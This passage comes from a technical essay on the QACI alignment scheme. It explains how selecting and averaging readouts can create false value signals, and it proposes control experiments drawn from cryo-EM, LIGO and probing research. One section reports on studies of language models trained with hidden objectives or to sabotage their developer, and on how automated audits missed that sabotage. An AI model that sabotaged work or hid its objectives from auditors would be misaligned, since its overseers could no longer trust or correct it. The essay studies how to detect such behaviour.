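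They also ran the method on 20,000 noisy images of Isaac Newton, with Einstein as the starting template. At very low SNR, the result resembled Einstein. At a slightly higher SNR, the estimate first approached Newton, then deteriorated as it began to fit the noise in those images. Expectation maximisation never lowers the likelihood, a standard measure of how well an estimate fits the data, so tracking the likelihood would not have revealed the deterioration.

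### When this applies to value readouts

A search creates an apparent value signal when people select or adjust readouts to fit some content, then read that content back from the result.

Suppose 10,000 meaningless probes each give random scores to 100 actions, and nobody knows which end of each probe's scale means "good". A researcher guesses the right scores and reverses every probe that correlates negatively with the guess. The average of the probes will then correlate at about 0.99 with the guess. With only 100 probes the correlation would be about 0.63, so a larger pool again makes the false signal look stronger. Using a few trusted verdicts to choose one sign for a whole weighted vote is much safer, because a single choice can't create a pattern across 100 actions.

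Selection does the same thing. In the earlier pool of a million readouts, about 4,150 matched the person's verdicts on all eight test pairs, and 251 of those were true. The 4,150 agree with each other on those pairs only because any that didn't match the verdicts were excluded. On a ninth pair not used in the selection, the meaningless readouts split about evenly, and the true ones provide an expected lead of 251.

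Structural biologists have tested the same distinction. In *Baited reconstruction with 2D template matching for high-resolution structure determination*, Lucas, Himes and Grigorieff (2023) searched microscope images with a template from which they had removed part of the molecule. Anything that appeared in the missing part had to come from the data rather than the template. For one bacterial enzyme, they removed the atoms around the site where a small molecule binds. The average of 55,627 detected particles showed the small molecule and the surrounding water almost exactly as in a published structure.

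In a second test, on ribosomes in yeast cells, they removed every twentieth building block, about 3% of the template's mass. The search still found over 99% of its previous targets. They then compared the density ρ in the removed regions when the search used the full template and when it used the incomplete one:

Ω = (ρ_full − ρ_omit) ÷ ρ_full

Ω is 0 if the template added nothing and 1 if it supplied everything. When Lucas and colleagues accepted weaker matches, Ω rose almost one for one with the predicted share of false detections.

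The same relation holds for the eight test pairs. The selected readouts have a lead of 4,150 on a pair used for selection and an expected lead of 251 on a new pair, assuming the meaningless readouts have no shared bias on the new pair. Ω is therefore (4,150 − 251) ÷ 4,150, or 94%, which is also the share of selected readouts that are meaningless.

### Whether QACI creates its own signal

QACI largely avoids this overlap. It selects location programs by whether they find a random file, and the file's contents have nothing to do with which actions are good. Neither the signature nor the rule that an answer must be a valid scoring function favours answers that match the designers' expectations. If the meaningless readouts outweigh the true ones, the exact sum should therefore favour something arbitrary, or whatever the shared biases favour, rather than a convincing imitation of human values.

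The overlap could return when an AI estimates the sum instead of computing it. If the AI can't compute what the garbage programs contribute, it might rely on its model of what the person would have written. Its estimate would then resemble the person's values whether or not the true readouts dominate the exact sum. If designers checked that the chosen action looked humane, they would be seeing the AI's starting assumption. The resemblance could disappear once a more capable successor computed more of the sum.

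A trusted check would also create an overlap between selection and testing if QACI used the person's test verdicts to reject readouts. Only verdicts not used in the selection could then provide evidence that the remaining readouts track the person's values.

### Probes that are consistent by construction

Language models provide a practical case. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), to find out what a model takes to be true without using any right answers. The method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. It then trains a probe on the model's activations to give each statement a probability, with the penalty

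(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers.

But a low penalty is not evidence that a probe has found knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that a probe can get a low penalty by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana". A probe can give the yes-statement a probability of 1 when that word is present and 0 when it is absent, and do the opposite for the no-statement. Its penalty is then zero, whatever the right answers are. When they added such irrelevant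 words to the questions, the search often produced probes that detected the words instead of the answers.

The number of possible probes makes this worse. With 1,000 questions and 4,096 activation values for each, a linear probe can usually fit any of the 2^1000 ways of assigning yes and no, with a penalty close to zero. The assignment that training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

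Laurito and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). They group similar activations and rescale each group separately, which removes prominent differences between groups, such as whether a word was added. This helped the probes find the intended answers despite the distractions. The method does not distinguish what the model takes to be true from what a character it is playing would believe.

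### Do models' choices reveal stable values?

Researchers disagree in a similar way about values inferred from a model's choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving money or saving a life. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility to every outcome. They treated each utility as a normal distribution and used its mean and spread to predict how often the model would choose that outcome.

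Larger models made more coherent choices. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are cyclic. The models were therefore not answering at random. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that value systems emerge as models grow.

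Coherence alone can't establish that fitted utilities reflect values, since any fixed rule avoids cycles. A model that always chose the outcome that comes first in the alphabet would have coherent preferences. The fitted utilities would describe its choices accurately but would be meaningless as a readout of anyone's values.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the format of a question can create apparent preferences. They found that leading models' answers to survey questions about cultural values changed with details of presentation, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others. They also revisited the finding that GPT-4o values the lives of people from some countries more than others, and found that the model usually expressed no preference when allowed to.

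The two findings are compatible, because a forced choice measures how consistently a model favours an option, not how strongly. Suppose a model is almost indifferent between two outcomes, but some trivial feature makes it choose the first 98% of the time. If both utilities have the same standard deviation, the fit puts their means about 2.9 standard deviations apart. A strong preference that produced the same 98% would give the same gap. Offering a neutral answer can distinguish the two cases, although a model might also choose that answer because its training discourages it from ranking lives.

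Correctly predicting new choices is better evidence of real structure than closely fitting old ones, because the fitting can't have created the agreement. By that standard, Gilg and colleagues found real structure with their probe. But the probe tracked whichever character the model was playing, so a preference that is predictable within one character can still change with the prompt.

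## Experiments that would show whether the true readouts still decide

The readouts in a pool can agree with each other, fit past choices closely and produce a convincing result even if the true ones have no effect. To find out whether the true readouts have an effect, experimenters have to change the pool and see what happens to the chosen action. There are five useful ways to do this, and scientists in other fields already use versions of most of them.

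### Reversing the true readouts

The most direct experiment is to reverse the true readouts' scores, so that 0.8 becomes 0.2, leave the other readouts unchanged, and count how often the chosen action changes. A low rate means that the true readouts have little influence on the choice. In the coin-flip pool of 10,000, reversing 20 true readouts changed the winner 16% of the time. Reversing 100 would change it about two-thirds of the time, and reversing 200 about 96%.

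A high rate is harder to interpret when there are many actions. Suppose there are 1,000, and the true readouts' contribution to the scores has a standard deviation a tenth of the noise's. The top few scores are so close together that reversing the true readouts changes the winner about a third of the time. But the original winner scores, on average, only 0.3 standard deviations higher on the true readouts than a randomly chosen action. The experimenters should therefore also record the winner's score on the true readouts.

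This experiment only works if someone knows which readouts are true, so it suits pools that the experimenters built themselves. Researchers can do something similar with a language model by editing a suspected cause out of its prompt. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used such edits to test explanations of models' behaviour. AI agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the effects of the edits no better than agents that had only read the transcript, so the tools did not replace making the edits.

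### Planting a known signal

Experimenters can also invent a scoring function, plant readouts that return its scores, and check whether the pool picks the action the function scores highest. They then lower the planted weight in steps and plot how often the choice is correct. In the pool of 10,000 with two actions, that rate would fall from 84% with 100 planted readouts to 58% with 20, and to 50% with none. The planted readouts no longer decide the choice once the rate is no better than it would be without them. The scoring function should be arbitrary, so that neither a shared bias nor the designers' expectations favour the same action.

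The curve shows how much weight true readouts would need, but not how much they have. It also applies only if real true readouts behave like the planted ones.

Physicists planted signals in this way at LIGO, a pair of American observatories that look for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space. A few team members could secretly add a fake signal. In 2007 the LIGO Scientific Collaboration planned to draw the number of fakes at random, with a mean of one. That gave a 37% chance of no fakes, so the analysts couldn't assume there was anything to find.

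The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* describes a strong fake signal that appeared in both detectors on 16 September 2010. Unaware that it was fake, the analysts alerted telescopes, estimated that noise would produce such a match once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing the first direct detection. The collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. They learned of the injection in March 2011, when they opened a sealed envelope.

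The analysts had found the signal but misjudged its source. They thought it came from two black holes, while the planters meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Bugs in the software that created the fake signal caused both mistakes. A planted readout can be faulty too, so experimenters need to check it before they attribute a failure to the pool.

An earlier fake signal had exposed a weakness in the search. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), it fell in a period of ground vibration at one site, and a filter for unreliable data removed that period from the main search. The signal appeared only in a second list of candidates, made with looser filtering. QACI's signatures and evaluation rule could likewise discard a real person's answer, and planting an answer would show whether they do.

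One or two secret signals are too few to plot a curve of the search's sensitivity, so Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) also added many simulated signals to the recorded data and checked which ones the search found, in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*.

AI researchers have also learned from planted signals. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to break another network's activations down into simpler features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered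 features were the most common ones. The designs had good overall scores despite missing the rare features, and a pool of readouts could likewise perform well after losing readouts with little weight.

### Planted objectives in language models

Researchers also train language models to have a hidden objective, then ask auditors to find it. In an early game, three of four human teams succeeded. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent working alone on the same model succeeded in only 13% of its attempts, partly because it fixated on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

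*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second AI write many text openings for the model to continue.

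The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest, even though both types had the same 14 behaviours. Good results with one kind of planted signal may therefore not carry over to another, or to an objective that nobody planted.

Some tools also added noise. One steered the models' activations towards honesty, which often led them to admit to misbehaviour they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

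Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, but *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included models that didn't. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, its developer, and mixed them with two benign versions. A human auditor used the results of an automated audit to sort all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would do this once in 32 attempts, so the result is encouraging but the sample is small. The saboteurs also hadn't learned to hide what they were doing.

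The automated audit caught only one of the three by itself. Individual conversations with the other two contained clear sabotage and stated plans for it, but this evidence disappeared when the system averaged over thousands of conversations. Many of those conversations showed milder misbehaviour that was also common in the benign versions. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores, and higher criticism is also used to test for a signal among the highest scores.

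### Running the search with nothing to find

The benign models show what auditors' results look like when there is no sabotage to find. The equivalent for a pool is to remove every true readout, rerun the whole procedure many times and record how confident the results appear, for example by measuring how far the winning action scores above the average. A large margin alone is weak evidence, because the winner among 1,000 equally good actions scores on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the real pool's margin falls within the usual range of the runs without true readouts, the true readouts probably no longer decide the result. A larger margin shows that the real pool contains something extra, but that could be a shared bias missing from those runs.

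LIGO's analysts can't switch off gravitational waves, so they shift one detector's recording by more than the time a wave takes to travel between the sites. Real waves then no longer line up, and any remaining matches are accidental. For the 2010 signal, Abadie and colleagues first tried 100 shifts, which showed only that accidental matches like it occur less than once in 23 years. They then used every multiple of five seconds across four months of data, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of data without matches from real waves.

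Five accidental matches were at least as strong as the signal, and all five paired the planted signal at one site with noise at the other. When the analysts cut out the eight seconds around the signal, no accidental match was that strong. An empty run can therefore produce overly strong matches if part of the signal remains in it, which would make the real result seem less significant than it is.

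For readouts, the nearest equivalent is to shuffle the person's test verdicts and search again. This preserves the correlations between readouts but breaks their connection to the person's values. With eight test pairs, there are 256 ways to reverse some or none of the verdicts, so the test can't show even a perfect result to be rarer than 1 in 256. Shuffling also can't expose a bias that matches the verdicts, such as the earlier bias towards short actions.

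Biologists who identify proteins from fragments mix false sequences, called decoys, in with the real ones. Any match to a decoy must be wrong, so the number of decoy matches indicates how many of the other matches are wrong. In the earlier pool with 251 true readouts and a shift of 3, about 72 readouts scored above 4. A million decoys would produce about 32 such scores, which suggests that 44% of the 72 are meaningless. Statisticians also use "knockoffs", which imitate each variable's correlations with the others but have no connection of their own to the outcome. Realistic decoys for QACI would need the biases that its garbage functions share, and nobody knows what those biases are.

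### Controls for probes

Probes also need to be tested on meaningless labels, because a flexible probe can learn almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they assigned a random label to every word in the vocabulary and trained probes to predict those labels instead.

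| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, reduced to 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could memorise random labels almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the activations represent parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents this comparison with random labels as a baseline for probes.

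The control task also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that random labels can make the task unrealistically easy, because a table of each word's label solves it for every word in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as on the probe's ability to memorise.

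The choice of control can reverse the conclusion. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on networks with up to 6.9 billion parameters, then had a language model describe the resulting features. When they fed noise into a trained network, the descriptions predicted when a feature would be active barely better than chance. With that control alone, the good scores on real text would have suggested that the features reflected something the network had learned. But on real text, networks with random weights often scored about as well as trained ones, so much of the apparent meaning may have come from the text itself.

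Another measure did separate the two, since features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. Korznikov and colleagues also found that common scores don't reflect such differences. When they fixed part of an autoencoder at random values and trained the rest, its interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

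### Comparing two halves of the pool

If the true readouts matter, two random halves of the pool should rank actions similarly. The experimenters average the scores in each half and calculate the correlation r between the two sets of averages, across many actions. The average over the full pool then has a correlation of

√(2r ÷ (1 + r))

with whatever the two halves have in common.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 readouts are true and give identical scores, and every readout's scores have the same spread. The correlation between the halves is about 0.33, and the formula gives 0.71 for the full pool. With 20 true readouts, that correlation between the halves drops to 0.02. Over 1,000 actions, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.03 in either direction, so this result would look the same as having no true readouts. A correlation near zero is therefore a sign that the meaningless readouts outweigh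 any true ones.

Cryo-EM researchers check their structures this way. They split their images into two halves, reconstruct the molecule from each half, and compare the results at increasingly fine levels of detail. They usually treat the level where the correlation falls to 0.143 as the resolution limit. At that level, by the formula above, the combined structure has a correlation of 0.5 with the signal that the halves share. But if both reconstructions start from the same photograph of Einstein, they both reproduce his face from noise and pass the check.

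A shared bias passes this test for the same reason. Even without any true readouts, a correlation of 0.0001 between the errors of meaningless readouts would also give a correlation of 0.33 between the halves. In general, a true share of α gives the same correlation between the halves as an error correlation of α², so only verdicts from outside the pool can distinguish the two.

The halves also have to be independent. LIGO once had two detectors at its Hanford site, where the same vibrations reached both. The 2010 search discarded the periods when only those two were running, because there was no way to estimate how often they would agree by accident. QACI has a similar problem with programs that differ only by an instruction that does nothing. All copies of a program should go into the same half, or the halves will agree because they contain the same readouts.

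### Adding more candidates

If averaging works, noise should shrink as the pool grows. To test this, experimenters can take a pool with no true readouts, average the scores of N readouts for each of many actions, and record how much the averages vary between actions. They then repeat this with larger N. In the table, a single readout's scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Readouts averaged | Spread with independent errors | Spread with a correlation of 0.01 |
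|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

As the pool grows, the error in its average shrinks as 1/√N if the readouts' errors are independent, but levels off at √ρ if they are correlated. If it levels off well above the lead that the true readouts provide, the noise outweighs them and a larger pool won't help.

Measuring how much random batches from the pool differ from each other would be a mistake. Every batch contains the shared bias, so the batches would agree more as they grew. Levelling off is also ambiguous in a pool that might contain true readouts, because their signal, like the shared bias, doesn't shrink as the batches grow.

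A curve that is still falling may level off later, because a small correlation becomes visible only after about 1/ρ readouts. In the running example with a true share of 0.1%, the correlation has to stay below four in ten million, so the experimenters would need at least 2.5 million readouts to check that it does. They should also plot the results against the effective number of readouts. Adding ever longer programs to QACI's sum barely raises that number, so the noise would level off even if every error were independent.

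### A small trial of QACI

All five experiments could be run in a toy world, but nobody seems to have published such a trial. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* groups the project's posts under headings such as blob location and metaethics, but has no heading for experiments. Orthogonal also discusses its research on a Discord server, so an unpublished trial may exist. A comment on carado's post about Orthogonal's strategy mentions the related problem of finding gliders, which are small moving patterns, in the Game of Life.

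*QACI the problem of blob location* requires the scheme to locate the AI as well as the question and the answer. A small trial could leave out the AI and do the rest exactly:

1. Fill a 64 by 64 Game of Life grid with random cells, and store a random 12-bit file in it as the question.
2. Add an answer-giver, a reserved block of cells with its own rule. It reads the file's cells at the start and writes a signed answer that scores eight actions from 0 to 3.
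3. Run every extraction program of up to 20 bits, about two million in total, and keep those that output the file.
4. For each of these, overwrite the cells it read with a new question and run the grid forward.
5. Run all the programs again to find signed answers, then average the scores by weight and choose an action.

The special rule for the answer-giver saves the experimenters from building a computer out of gliders. It also means they know the right answer to every question.

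Suppose the shortest useful programs have 14 bits, 12 to give a starting cell and two to give a direction, and longer programs can read cells in more complicated patterns. About one reading in 4,096 will match a 12-bit file by chance, so about 500 programs will find the file in the wrong place. If each extra bit divides a program's weight by four, these 500 have an effective number of about 14. A 14-bit program that finds the real file would hold about 11% of the weight. Storing the file in a pattern that takes 17 bits to describe would lower this to 0.2%, so the experimenters can vary the true share by changing the pattern.

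The same calculation applies to the answers. With a 12-bit signature, the real answer would hold about 11% of the weight at the correct location, so the overall true share would be 11% of 11%, or 1.2%. Without a signature, that share would be about three in a million.

The effective number for whole readouts is harder to predict. If the accidental answers at different wrong locations are independent, it could be about 14 × 14, nearly 200. But overwriting 12 cells leaves most of the grid unchanged at first, so many wrong locations may lead to the same accidental answers, which would keep the effective number close to 14. Even if the answer-giver scored one action 3 and another 0, the better action would win only about 63% of the time with an effective number near 200, and 53% with one near 14. With these settings, the accidental answers would probably outweigh the true readouts, but longer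 signatures would help.

The experimenters could replace these estimates with counts. In each of, say, 1,000 random grids, they would record the true share, the effective number and the average correlation between wrong readouts' scores. They could also run the trial with and without normalisation to see which effect is larger. At this size, they could calculate exact values for the simplicity weights that Leake and Persson sketch.

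The numbers would depend on arbitrary choices of programming language and automaton. With programs this short, a different language could make the true program several bits longer, and each added bit would divide its weight by four, so the trial should use several languages. The Game of Life also tends to become mostly empty, which would fill wrong answers with zeros and could give them a shared bias that other automata wouldn't produce.

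Larger worlds would differ from the toy world in more basic ways. QACI's files and signatures are so long that almost no accidental match of this kind would occur on an ordinary computer. Its wrong readouts would have to come from elsewhere, such as programs that compute the signature themselves or universes vast enough to contain chance copies. The true readouts could therefore be outweighed in the toy world but still decide the result in QACI, or the reverse. How the three counts change as the grid, the files and the programs grow would be more informative than any single result. But a grid of 4,096 cells is too small to contain a civilisation that forges answers, so even a clear success would leave the danger from planted readouts untested.
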